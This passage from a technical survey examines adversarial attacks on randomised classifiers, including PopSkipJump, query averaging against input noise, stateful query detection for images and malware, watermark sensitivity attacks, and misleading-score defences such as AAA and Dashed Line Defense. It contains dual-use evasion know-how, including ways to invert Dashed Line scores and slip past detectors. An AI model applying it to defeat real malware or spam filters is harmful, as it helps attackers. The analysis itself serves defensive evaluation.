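where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1, z is the position of the boundary, s is the steepness of the change there and ε is the share of wrong labels far from the boundary. The attacker sends each query to the point where the answer should reveal most about z, s and ε together. The search stops when ten more queries would save no more than ten in the next step. If the labels turn out to be reliable, the procedure reduces to ordinary binary search.

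The attacker then uses the estimated noise to decide how many displaced copies to send, aiming for a direction as accurate as HopSkipJump would get without noise. This step takes at least a hundred times as many queries as the search, but the attacker can send them all at once because no query depends on the answer to another.

PopSkipJump also displaces the copies much further, about 220 times HopSkipJump's default distance on MNIST. When a defence randomises the input or the model, the probability of a label changes gradually across the boundary, so copies close to the boundary get nearly random labels. The formula below implies that, for small displacements, doubling the distance cuts the number of copies needed to a quarter. The larger distance did not noticeably harm the attack on undefended classifiers, although a curved boundary eventually limits how large the distance can be. A larger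 step helps against noisy scores in the same way.

### What flipped labels cost the attacker

The number of copies comes from a formula for the accuracy of the estimated direction:

n ≈ (C²/α²) · (d − 1)/(1 − C²).

Here d is the number of input dimensions and C is the expected cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. α is the average signal per probe, or how strongly a copy's label correlates with its displacement across the boundary. For a sharp boundary and no noise, α is √(2/π), or about 0.8. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, so with n = 100 the formula gives C = 0.14, which means the estimated direction is 82 degrees off. HopSkipJump makes progress by repeating such poor estimates over many rounds.

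If each label is wrong with probability ε, the signal shrinks from α to (1 − ε)α − εα = (1 − 2ε)α, because a wrong label moves the average as far in the wrong direction as a correct label moves it in the right one. Since n is proportional to 1/α², the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many probes for the same accuracy. In the example, flipping 10% of labels raises n from 100 to 156.

This derivation assumes that a flip always turns one side's label into the other's, as it does in a detector with only two labels. The MNIST test had ten labels, so a flip on the far side of the boundary usually produced another wrong digit, and the attacker could still tell that the picture had left its original class. Only one in nine of these flips restored the original label, so the signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 10ε/9 instead.

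| Labels flipped | Cost factor, two labels | Cost factor, ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| 45% | 100 | 4 |

Flipping labels therefore protects a malicious-or-benign detector better than the MNIST result suggests, but the attacker needs only slightly more queries until the labels are close to useless. A detector that flips 10% of its labels misclassifies one ordinary item in ten and makes the attacker send about 50% more queries.

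The measured query counts rose by a factor of 1.25 at 5% and 1.26 at 10%. The 10% figure is close to the ten-label prediction, but the 5% figure is too high. These results are a poor test of the formula because the implementation allowed only two values for the noise level, which probably also explains why the two counts are almost the same.

The formula treats the boundary as flat near the input, and the flips as independent from one copy to the next. If a detector gives the same wrong label throughout a neighbourhood, it has a different boundary there, and extra probes only map that boundary more accurately. The required number of copies also rises steeply if the search has misplaced their centre. For a sharp boundary, it grows by a factor of e^((Δ/β)²), where Δ is the distance from the centre to the boundary and β is the typical displacement in that direction. This factor is 2.7 when Δ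 equals β and 55 when Δ is twice β, so an attacker who saves queries on the search can need far more extra queries in the next step than the search saved.

The factor is also not a minimum for evasion, because it is the increase in queries needed to match the noise-free attack round for round. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gave HopSkipJump up to five times its usual number of copies per round on an undefended MNIST classifier. Each round improved, but the result for a given total number of queries was about the same. They conclude that the exact sample size is not essential to PopSkipJump's success.

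### Randomised image classifiers

Defenders rarely flip labels at a fixed rate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore also tested PopSkipJump on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 against four other sources of randomness:

- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network;
- small random noise on the input;
- random cropping and resizing of the picture;
- drawing the label at random according to the model's own class probabilities.

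After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump had found changes against each defence that were about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the undefended classifiers. HopSkipJump failed even at low noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that these defences offer "almost no extra robustness" to decision-based attacks.

That holds only for an attacker who can make many queries, because the experiments let the number of queries grow with the noise, and an attack could take a million at the highest noise levels. The paper says that the feasibility of such attacks will depend greatly on the noise level. The input noise tested was also weak, at most 0.01 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10.

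Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, tested PopSkipJump against stronger noise on CIFAR-10, allowing it 20,000 queries and a total change of length 3. They added noise to every input, as in Random Noise Defense, and measured how often the attack failed on 100 images that the undefended classifier gets right.

| Input noise | Clean accuracy | Attack failure rate |
|---|---|---|
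| None | 95% | 47% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 71% |
| 0.07 | 65% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 33% |

Zimmer and colleagues first report the result for noise of 0.07, where the defender gains 13 points of robustness and loses 30 points of clean accuracy. This makes the defence look worse than it needs to, since noise of 0.05 adds 24 points of robustness and lowers accuracy by 13. Above 0.05, attacks fail less often, probably because the classifier gets many of the pictures wrong even without an attacker. Still, a 13-point loss of accuracy would rule out most uses, and noise of 0.02, which hardly reduces accuracy, adds only 6 points of robustness.

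The 47% in the first row is surprisingly high for a classifier with no defence. This may be partly because the two groups count success differently. PopSkipJump searches for the boundary and can stop just short of it, at an input that still gets its original label. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues allow for this by moving every result onto the true boundary before measuring its distance, which requires access to the model's internals. Zimmer and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the final input gets a wrong label. Some of their failures may therefore be inputs just short of the boundary, which an attacker could fix by going slightly further.

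An input exactly on the boundary would also be of limited use against a random classifier, which would label it correctly half the time. An attacker with only one chance to deliver a malicious file would want much better odds, and would have to move the input further past the boundary to get them.

### Noise only for uncertain inputs

Zimmer and colleagues propose adding noise only when the classifier's confidence in its top class is below a threshold τ. A decision-based attacker has to find the boundary between two classes, where both are equally likely and neither can have a probability above one half. The classifier is usually more confident than that on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, 90% of the correctly classified test images had a confidence above 90%. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, 80% had a confidence above 50%. The defender can therefore disrupt the attacker's search without affecting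 most users, and doesn't have to retrain the model.

On CIFAR-10, applying noise of 0.05 only when the classifier's confidence was below 0.8, rather than to every image, raised clean accuracy from 82% to 94%. The PopSkipJump attack's failure rate fell from 71% to 59%, still 12 points higher than against the undefended classifier. With random cropping, the best setting kept the attack's failure rate at 49%, the same as cropping every image, and raised clean accuracy from 67% to 94%.

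The recovery of clean accuracy is well established, since Zimmer and colleagues measured it on the full test sets. The gains in robustness are less certain because they were measured on only 100 images, which gives a failure rate near 50% a standard error of about 5 points. The same undefended CIFAR-10 classifier scored 47% in the noise experiments and 41% in the cropping experiments. Zimmer and colleagues report gains of 8 or 9 points at equal accuracy, but they compared the best of 66 combinations of noise and threshold with six settings of the ordinary defence, and the best of so many uncertain measurements will tend to look better than it is.

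Their results for another attack, SurFree, show that such measurements can be unstable. SurFree relies on repeatable labels, so they paired it with a deterministic defence, JPEG compression. On CIFAR-100, raising the threshold from 0.99 to 1 increased the failure rate from 49% to 85%, while clean accuracy stayed at 56%.

On ImageNet, noise helped the attacker. Without a defence, PopSkipJump failed on 97% of pictures, even with 40,000 queries, but it failed on 91% when noise of 0.05 was added to every input. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that with so many classes and such large inputs, noise more easily changes a picture's label to a wrong class, which is all an untargeted attacker needs. Because the attack almost always failed even without a defence, these results are weak evidence of how well the defence works.

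Adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered images with correct labels, protected the model far better than randomness did. At 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the PopSkipJump attack failed on 83% of images against an adversarially trained model, compared with 43% when the defender randomly cropped only uncertain images and 37% when the defender randomly cropped all images. However, adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and a defender can't add it to a finished model.

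### The precedent in watermarking

Copy-protection engineers met the same attack in the 1990s. A digital watermark is a faint pattern that marks a picture, film or recording as protected, and a recorder with a built-in detector will not copy anything that carries it. Anyone who owns the recorder can query the detector as often as they like. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) point out in *Fraternal Twins* that removing a watermark through such queries and evading a classifier are the same optimisation problem, although the two research communities had worked on it separately.

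The proposal to randomise the detector's decision goes back to a 1997 patent application, for which Philips later received the patent *Device for optically scanning a record carrier* (Linnartz, Maes and colleagues, 2002). The patent describes an attacker who degrades a picture until the detector can only just detect the watermark, then changes one pixel at a time to see which ones flip the decision. The proposed detector computes a correlation y between the picture and the watermark. It always reports the watermark if y is above an upper threshold, never reports it if y is below a lower threshold, and answers at random if y is in between.

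They addressed two weaknesses of this idea. If the detector tosses a fair coin everywhere between the thresholds, the first "no watermark" shows the attacker roughly where the upper threshold is. So they made the probability of detection rise smoothly with y, and found that the best curve was a raised cosine, a gentle S-shape. But an attacker can still submit the same picture a hundred times and use the counts of each answer to work out its position on the curve. They therefore derived the random number from the picture itself, so a repeated picture always gets the same answer. That may do little against an attack like HopSkipJump, which sends slightly different inputs anyway.

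The patent promises to increase the attacker's work by several orders of magnitude but reports no measurements. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, analyse the leak in terms of information. A detector with two answers reveals at most one bit per query. If it flips its answers independently with probability ε, information theory lowers that limit to

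1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits. This is 0.53 bits at a flip rate of 10% and 0.007 at 45%. As ε approaches one half, the limit shrinks in proportion to (1 − 2ε)², the same rate as in the formula for PopSkipJump. An attacker with a cleverer search might need fewer queries overall but couldn't avoid that growth.

Later designs randomised the computation instead of the answer. In *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (Venkatesan and Jakubowski, 2005), the detector uses secret coin flips to pick subsets of the data, tests each for the watermark and takes the median result. *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors* (El Choubassi and Moulin, 2007) presented a successful attack on randomised detectors. In *On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* (2009), El Choubassi and Moulin gave a general method that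 reduces a randomised detector to an equivalent deterministic one and attacks that. They concluded that the randomised detector inherits the weaknesses of its deterministic equivalent. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the same equivalence for classifiers when they treat the boundary set by the majority vote over infinitely many repeats as the real one.

El Choubassi and Moulin also studied changing the detection rule itself as a defense. In *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, they calculate how much the attacker learns per measurement when the detector deliberately uses a slightly wrong statistical model of the picture. In their example, this cut the attacker's information about eightfold, from 3,183 to about 411 units. The exponent that controls the detector's error rate fell by only 6%, from 0.00699 to 0.00658. With 10,000 picture coefficients, the upper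 bound on the error rate would grow 60-fold but stay below 10⁻²⁸. A watermark detector can tolerate this increase because its designer chose the pattern it looks for and spread it over the whole picture. Malware and spam detectors have no such margin of accuracy, so this result does not carry over to them.

Quiring and colleagues built a watermark detector that works normally for plausible versions of the protected picture, such as brighter or compressed copies, and answers at random for everything else. Attacks on watermarks often begin with an image full of noise or grey pixels, which an ordinary user would never submit. They tested the detector on 50 photographs against an established attack that sees only its decisions. With a suitable limit on what counted as plausible, the watermark survived and the attacker's pictures were visibly damaged. The attack succeeded when the limit was looser.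 Tightening it too far risked wrong answers for legitimate pictures, and the attack began to follow the edge of the plausible region instead. An attacker who searches only among plausible pictures would still get reliable answers.

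## Repeated queries: averaging the noise away, and spotting the repetition

If a classifier adds fresh noise to each answer, an attacker can send the same input several times and average the answers. More repeats remove more of the noise, but they also produce long runs of nearly identical queries, which a defender can look for. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and one study covers malware detectors.

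### How many repeats the attacker needs

Averaging M independent answers divides the typical size of their noise by √M. In the earlier example, noise of 0.01 in each answer, or about 0.014 in the difference between two, hid a score change of 0.001. If the attacker averages M such pairs, the noise in the difference falls to 0.014/√M. Reducing it to the size of the score change requires 200 pairs, or 400 queries for a single comparison. Even then, the averaged difference has the wrong sign 16% of the time.

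| Pairs averaged | Queries | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 47% |
| 10 | 20 | 41% |
| 100 | 200 | 24% |
| 200 | 400 | 16% |
| 800 | 1,600 | 2% |

The number of pairs needed grows with the square of the noise and shrinks with the square of the change in score. If a larger step changes the score by 0.01, two pairs are as good as 200 were before. So an attacker who can take a larger step gains much more from doing so than from a few repeats.

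### Averaging against Random Noise Defense

Qin and colleagues tested averaging against their own defence, with input noise of 0.02 and M = 1, 5 and 10. In one test, they raised the query budget in proportion to M, from 10,000 to 100,000, so that the attack could take the same number of steps each time. On CIFAR-10, the failure rate of NES fell from 48.4% at M = 1 to 36.1% at M = 5 and 34.2% at M = 10, while the average number of queries per success rose from 1,448 to 4,078 and 5,763. On ImageNet, the failure rate fell only from 76.2% to 69.1%, while the queries per success tripled.

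These attacks used a step of 0.001, which is small compared with the defender's noise. With a step of 0.01 and no averaging, NES failed on just 6% of CIFAR-10 images.

In the other test, the budget stayed at 10,000 queries. The table gives failure rates for M = 1 and M = 10.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 48.4% → 44.3% | 76.2% → 78.1% |
| ZO-signSGD | 49.3% → 42.1% | 82.5% → 86.1% |
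| Bandit | 69.6% → 54.3% | 60.4% → 49.0% |
| Square | 30.1% → 12.1% | 35.3% → 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% → 19.1% | 53.2% → 43.1% |
| SimBA | 65.0% → 39.6% | 89.1% → 86.9% |
| ECO | 72.0% → 79.3% | 66.6% → 69.2% |

Averaging more than halved the failure rate of Square Attack but did little for NES, which got slightly worse on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues suggest that NES loses more from taking fewer steps than it gains from less noisy answers. At 60 differences per step, 10,000 queries allow at most about 166 steps, or about 16 if each query is repeated ten times.

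NES also has less to gain, because it already averages over many directions. Suppose it tries m random directions, repeats each pair of queries M times, and gets answers with noise σ. Where the score is roughly a straight line, the expected squared error of its gradient estimate is

(d + 1)‖∇f‖²/m + 2σ²d/(μ²mM).

The first term is the error from trying too few directions, and the second is the error from noise. Repeating queries shrinks only the second term, while trying more directions shrinks both. For the same number of queries, trying a new direction therefore always reduces the error in NES more than repeating an old one.

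Square Attack bases each move on a single comparison, so averaging makes wrong moves and stalls less likely. Averaging also helps Bandit, probably because fewer bad estimates carry over into later steps. ECO, another search-based attack, does not fit this explanation because it got worse with averaging on both datasets.

Small differences in this table mean little. On both datasets, Square Attack's failure rate without averaging is about nine percentage points higher here than in the same paper's appendix, although the stated settings are the same. The two-point rise for NES on ImageNet was measured on 1,000 images and could be due to chance.

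### Does averaging have a limit?

Qin and colleagues argue that averaging can help an attacker only so much. They derive a bound on the convergence error of an attack that averages, and one of its terms is proportional to

(ν⁴/μ²) · d³ · (M + 1)/M.

This term never falls below ν⁴d³/μ², however large M becomes. They conclude that averaging helps only to a limited extent, especially when the defender's noise is much larger than the attacker's step.

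But this limit applies to an upper bound, not to the attack itself. With unlimited repeats, the attacker learns f_ν(x + μu) − f_ν(x) exactly, where f_ν is the score f smoothed by the defender's noise, and so runs the ordinary noise-free attack on a slightly different function. Smoothing never makes a function steeper or more sharply curved, so the ordinary convergence bound applies to f_ν, and that bound has no term in ν. The leftover term comes from how the proof handles the noise. The difference between f_ν and f also gives the defender little protection, because the noise affects the deployed classifier's answers too.

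Qin and colleagues also point out that going from five repeats to ten helped less than going from one to five. Averaging alone would predict this, because it divides the noise by the square root of the number of repeats. Five repeats remove 55% of the noise, and ten remove 68%.

Dashtbani and colleagues went further, to 100 repeats. They ran Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network protected by Random Noise Defense, again with noise of 0.02.

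| Repeats per input | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% |
| 5 | 67.2% |
| 10 | 74.2% |
| 25 | 94.9% |
| 50 | 91.4% |
| 100 | 84.9% |

A success rate of 95% is close to the 100% that Square Attack reached on the undefended network, so any limit must be very high. A fixed query budget would produce the later decline. Dashtbani and colleagues state a budget of 10,000 queries for all their tests, which allows 400 inputs at 25 repeats each but only 100 inputs at 100 repeats. But the jump between 10 and 25 repeats is suspiciously large and appears for every defence they tested. The results up to 10 repeats come from 2,000 images and the rest from a different set of 1,000, so other settings may also have changed.

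Their own defence, random scaling of the logits, held up better. With the widest range of scaling factors, the attack succeeded on 36% of images without repeats, 43% with ten and 73% with 100. They accept that an attacker with enough repeats can remove the effect of the randomness.

### Fresh noise, noise fixed by the input, and constant noise

All these tests used fresh noise, but a defender can prevent simple averaging by adding the same noise each time an input is repeated. *ADS-C* (2026) describes a defence against model copying that derives its changes to the scores from the input and a fixed seed, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information. However, any input that gets a wrong label gets it every time. A malware scanner that stores its first verdict on each file and returns it to later users has the same property, even if nobody intended it.

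*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) gives a similar reason for avoiding fresh randomness. The defence replaces the attacker's loss with either a higher or a lower value. If it picked between them at random, an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared. The paper puts the average at five queries when the two values are equally likely, but a direct calculation gives three, because the first query reveals one value and the other takes two more on average.

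An attacker can often average over nearby inputs instead of identical ones. If the noise depends on the exact input, changing one pixel by the smallest possible amount produces a new noise draw and leaves the true score almost unchanged. Averaging over M such variants reduces the error by a factor of √M, as before. NES needs no modification because each direction it tries is already a different input.

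A defender could prevent this by giving similar inputs the same noise, but then the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from another. In the extreme case, the defender adds a single pattern v₀ to every input, and the attacker measures

f(x + μu + νv₀) − f(x + νv₀).

This is the noise-free change in the score at a slightly shifted point. The defender has replaced one fixed classifier with another and may have lost some clean accuracy. A programmer would accidentally produce this schedule by resetting the random number generator to the same seed before every query.

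| Noise | Repeating one input | Averaging nearby inputs | Comparing two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh for each query | Removes the noise | Removes the noise | Noisy |
| Fixed by the exact input | Reveals nothing new | Removes the noise | Noisy |
| One pattern for all inputs | Reveals nothing new | Unnecessary | No noise |

Fixed noise therefore works best if it changes over roughly the distance of the attacker's step. If it changes over much shorter distances, the attacker can average it away by querying close neighbours, and if it changes over much longer ones, it is nearly the same at both ends of the step and cancels out.

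### What a query costs

Averaging only multiplies the number of queries, so noise protects a classifier only to the extent that the extra money and time deter the attacker. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, quote a price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries for Google's image service. Square Attack needed 115 queries on average against one of Dashtbani and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 networks. If noise forced the attacker to make 400 queries for each of 115 comparisons, the attack would take 46,000 queries. At 1,800 requests a minute, the queries could be sent in 26 minutes. At Google's price, they would cost $69 instead of 17 cents, which would deter few attackers.

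The same increase is prohibitive if the attacker is penalized for flagged queries. A score-based attack starts from an input that the classifier flags, so almost every query is flagged until the attack succeeds. If the attacker loses one account for every ten flagged queries, the attack uses up 12 accounts against an undefended classifier and 4,600 when it has to average away the noise.

A hard limit on queries also makes repeats less worthwhile. *CREDIT* (2026), which adds noise to a model's answers to protect it from copying, reports that repeating each query m times under a fixed limit leaves only 1/m as many distinct queries and produces a much worse copy, and concludes that averaging is impractical. This shows that repeats are a poor use of limited queries, but an attacker who trains a copy on many distinct noisy answers averages out some of the noise without repeating any query.

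### Detecting runs of similar queries

Stateful detection makes repeated queries risky for the attacker. The defence of Chen, Carlini and Wagner stores each account's recent queries and compares every new one with them. A neural network converts each image into 256 numbers, which are similar for images that look alike, even if one is slightly shifted or rotated. The system finds the 50 stored queries closest to the new one and computes their average distance from it. If this falls below a threshold, the system reports an attack, clears the stored queries and can cancel the account. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

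They tested the system on classifiers that return only labels. Both attacks below eventually succeeded every time, as long as the attacker could replace each cancelled account.

| Attack | Average queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|
| NES, label-only version | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks triggered one detection for every 51 queries. The system needs 50 stored queries before it can flag another, so it caught the attacks about as fast as its design allows. At that rate, an attacker who averages 200 pairs of queries for a single comparison would lose about eight accounts.

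The appendix measures the same trade-off in a case where the attacker averages to turn labels into scores, with no added noise to remove. The label-only version of NES estimates the score at a point by sending several nearby inputs and counting the labels. Chen, Carlini and Wagner compared 2 nearby inputs per estimate with 50, in versions of the attack that transform each picture to hide the similarity between queries. When the attacker rotated the pictures, the larger sample raised the success rate from 7% to 50%, but detections rose from 198 to 5,784. When the attacker rescaled the pixel values, success rose from 27% to 83% and detections from 246 to 6,614.

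The most effective disguise came from a neural network trained to alter pictures without changing their labels. With it, the attack succeeded on 76% of images and was detected 97 times per success. To estimate the time and money needed to avoid detection, Chen, Carlini and Wagner imagine an attacker who knows exactly which queries would set off the alarm. If the system keeps queries for 100 hours, waiting for them to expire 97 times takes more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by submitting unrelated pictures, which raises the cost of the attack from about $20 to about $1,500. Storing 100 hours of queries costs the defender at most $0.14 a month per user.

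### Stateful detection for malware

Malware detectors often describe a program by a long list of features that are either present or absent, so an attacker cannot make the tiny changes that give away an attack on an image classifier. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, built a stateful defence for this setting. It pools the queries of all users, because an attacker can open many accounts, and keeps the latest 10,000. Each new query gets several scores:

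- how close it is to the most similar earlier query;
- how many features it shares with an earlier query;
- whether it has an unusual number of features;
- how badly an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary feature lists, reproduces it.

A small model combines these scores to detect whether an attack is under way. If it detects one, the system returns "malware" regardless of the classifier's output, and the attacker may not notice the change.

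Rashid and Such placed MalProtect in front of six existing classifiers and tested it on two collections of Android programs, AndroZoo and DREBIN, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. The classifiers returned only labels. The table gives the results for an attacker who knew the classifier's training data. Each evasion rate is an average over the six classifiers. The rates without MalProtect are the peak rates, and those with it are for the better of its two versions.

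| Collection | Without MalProtect | With MalProtect | Queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 84% | 13% | 6 |
| SLEIPNIR | 94% | 5% | 6 |
| DREBIN | 91% | 6% | 2 |

An attacker without that knowledge evaded MalProtect at most about 18% of the time. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector, adapted to malware features, did much worse against the better-informed attacker, who evaded it on average 38%, 50% and 70% of the time on the three collections. Measuring similarity alone appears to work poorly for malware. In MalProtect, the autoencoder influenced the decision most, and the similarity scores mattered less.

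An attacker who knew everything about MalProtect gained little, but Rashid and Such tried only one such strategy, against one of the classifiers. They report a false positive rate close to that of the classifier alone, though the harmless queries in that test were random programs from the collections. A developer who submits a dozen builds of the same program in a day would look much more like an attacker, but the test included no such users. Checking the full history took about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds per query in the worst case.

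### How well the detectors have held up

Later work has exposed weaknesses in the first image detectors. *Blacklight* (2020) argues that the system of Chen, Carlini and Wagner catches only a small share of an attack's queries because it resets after each detection, so a persistent attacker with many accounts can continue. Blacklight compares short fingerprints of each image with those of all earlier queries, from any account. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can leave long gaps between queries, which forces the defender to store and search a long history.

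Attackers have also learned to make their queries just different enough to avoid detection. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested an attack in *Query Provenance Analysis* that uses the detector's rejections to find out how similar two queries can be without being flagged. It succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, another detector based on image fingerprints. Li and colleagues' own system links each query to the most similar earlier ones and looks for the branching pattern that attacks leave. It reduced the success rate to 4%, with false alarms on 0.04% of queries. However, the attack was designed against the older kind of detector, so the 4% may not last once attackers adapt to the new one.

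A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate that capture this trade-off. The trade-off can be severe. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), Lee, Fang and Chang hid attack queries among ordinary pictures and surveillance-camera stills, and the stills look much like one another. With its recommended settings, Blacklight caught 97% of the attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, but it also flagged 31% and 42% of the harmless ones, mostly camera stills. When Lee and colleagues tuned it to avoid false alarms, it caught only 67% and 54% of the attack queries.

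Once their own system has found a run of similar queries, it also tests whether the classifier's scores for them are correlated over time, as they are when an attacker is gradually pushing a score down. On CIFAR-10, this caught all the attack queries and wrongly flagged an average of 0% of harmless ones. On ImageNet, it caught at least 98% of the queries from each attack and wrongly flagged an average of 6% of harmless ones.

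### Noise and detection together

In principle, noise and stateful detection should reinforce each other, since noise forces the attacker to send more queries and detection makes the attacker lose more accounts as queries increase. Successful NES attacks on CIFAR-10 took 280 queries on average without noise and 5,763 with noise and ten repeats. If the attacker lost an account every 51 queries, as in the tests of Chen, Carlini and Wagner, the losses would rise from about 5 accounts to 113. Dashtbani and colleagues also argue that repeated queries make an attack easier to detect, but they did not test this.

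Noise might also fix a weakness that Chen, Carlini and Wagner found in their own detector. If a classifier returns scores, an attacker can estimate the score at one point from the scores at two points further away, because the score changes almost in a straight line over short distances. The detector then never receives the inputs that matter, and they report that NES can evade it this way. But this estimate greatly magnifies any noise. If the two points are 100 times closer to each other than to the point of interest, noise of 0.01 in each score becomes an error of about 1.4, which makes the estimate useless for a score between 0 and 1.

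Some detectors would miss the repetition, however. Lee and colleagues included runs of one picture with random noise added, as an example of harmless but similar queries, and their second check cleared all of them. An attacker who averages many answers at one point produces a very similar run, because the true score doesn't change until the attacker moves to another point. The system might therefore catch the attack only after several moves, when the scores begin to show a trend.

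No published experiment seems to test an attacker who averages answers to repeated queries against both added noise and a stateful detector. The closest is the study by Rashid and Such, which used MalProtect, a stateful detector, to protect six classifiers. Two of these, Morphence and StratDef, are moving target defences, which answer from a changing set of models. However, the attackers looked for new combinations of features instead of repeating queries to average the answers. The study therefore shows that a defender can combine a changing classifier with stateful detection, but not how much harder the changes make the attack.

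## Misleading scores that do not vary between queries

A defender can keep the label correct but change the scores by a fixed rule, so that an attacker who follows them moves away from evasion. Averaging repeated queries removes fresh noise, but it does not help here because every repeat returns the same wrong score. The rule cannot mislead the attacker all the way to the decision boundary, because the correct label still changes at the same inputs as before, and the top class's displayed lead over the runner-up must reach zero there. If the displayed lead rises along part of the path to the boundary, it must fall along another part. All the evidence comes from image classifiers.

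### Reversing the slope in short stretches

The defence of Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, known as AAA, changes the margin L between the two largest logits. It divides the possible margins into intervals of width τ. The linear version then mirrors each margin within its interval:

L′ = A − α(L − A), with A = (⌊L/τ⌋ + ½)τ,

where A is the midpoint of the interval. With their settings of τ = 6 and α = 1, a true margin of 5 appears as 1, and a true margin of 1 appears as 5. An attacker who is getting close to evasion therefore sees the margin rise, and a random search rejects every such step. The scores catch up at the edge of an interval, where a true margin of 6.1 appears as 11.9 and one of 5.9 as 0.1. An attacker who takes that step stores 0.1 as the best result so far. After that, no smaller margin in the interval looks like an improvement, so the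 attacker has to cross the whole interval in one move.

AAA then searches for logits that have the margin L′ and keep the stated confidence close to a calibrated value. This search raised the processing time per image from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

Chen and colleagues ran Square Attack with 2,500 queries against a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 95%. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.1% without a defence, 49% with Random Noise Defense, 67% with adversarial training and 81% with linear AAA. For a WideResNet-50 on ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 9%, 51%, 51% and 63%. AAA did not lower clean accuracy on either network, and it reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 3.5% to 2.5%.

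### Changing direction when progress stops

When Chen and colleagues let an attacker with 100 queries look for higher margins instead of lower ones, accuracy under attack with the linear version fell from 81% to 57%. They therefore designed a second version, which in simplified form is

L′ = L − ατ sin(2π(L − A)/τ), with α = 0.7.

The misleading scores reverse the slope over about the middle 43% of each interval and make it steeper than normal near the edges. Attacks that always went uphill, or that searched in both directions, left accuracy at about 76%, compared with 78% for the ordinary attack. The tests did not include an attacker that changed direction along the way.

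An attacker who gets stuck can make progress by changing direction. Starting from a margin of 6 and minimising the displayed margin, the attacker gets stuck at a true margin of about 4.3, which is displayed as 0.2. From there, the displayed margin rises to 5.8 as the true one falls to 1.7, and then both fall to zero. Two changes of direction can therefore be enough to cross the interval, although maximising the displayed margin may also take the attacker back towards 6. In Dashtbani and colleagues' Pendulum attack, the attacker switches between minimising and maximising after k tries without progress. They report that this raised the success rate against the sine version by more than 35%. *Dashed Line Defense* describes the same method and tests it on three ImageNet networks. On one, a RegNet, the method cut accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

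### Dashed Line Defense

The paper's own defence breaks up the smooth stretches that make this attack possible. If B is the lower edge of the interval and r = L − B, the defence returns one of two values:

- upper branch: B + hτ + (1 − h)r
- lower branch: B + hτ − hr

Thin strips alternate between the two branches, and the branch used depends on which strip r falls into. In the experiments, τ was 6, h was 0.3 and each strip covered 2% of the interval. A true margin of 4.0 then appears as 0.60, 3.9 as 4.53 and 3.8 as 0.66. Once the attacker has stored 0.60, every smaller margin in the interval looks worse. An attacker who is maximising gets stuck on the upper branch in the same way.

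The paper tested four search rules, all based on Square Attack with 2,500 queries. The table shows how many ImageNet pictures a WideResNet-50 still classified correctly after the attack, out of those it classified correctly before. Simulated annealing accepts some changes that look worse, with a probability that shrinks over time.

| Search rule | No defence | Input noise 0.02 | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line |
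|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Switching direction | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepting worse changes half the time | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Switching direction barely weakens the attack when there is no defence, so an attacker can use it without knowing what the target does. Dashed Line Defense has the highest worst-case accuracy, at 60.9%. However, the attack that produced this figure is weak, since it left accuracy at 58.1% even on the undefended network. At its starting temperature, the attack accepts a change that looks worse by one unit 96% of the time, so it begins almost as a random walk. These four rules did not break the defence, but a strong adaptive attack might.

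An attacker who knows τ and h can undo the distortion completely. The upper branch only produces values in the top 70% of an interval and the lower branch only values in the bottom 30%, so the attacker can tell which branch produced each score. For example, a displayed margin of 0.60 is below hτ = 1.8, so it comes from the lower branch, and r = (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0. The attacker needs no extra queries, but the scores must have enough decimal places. The paper did not test this attack. A defender could keep τ and h secret, but an attacker could probably estimate them from the jumps in the scores along a line between two inputs.

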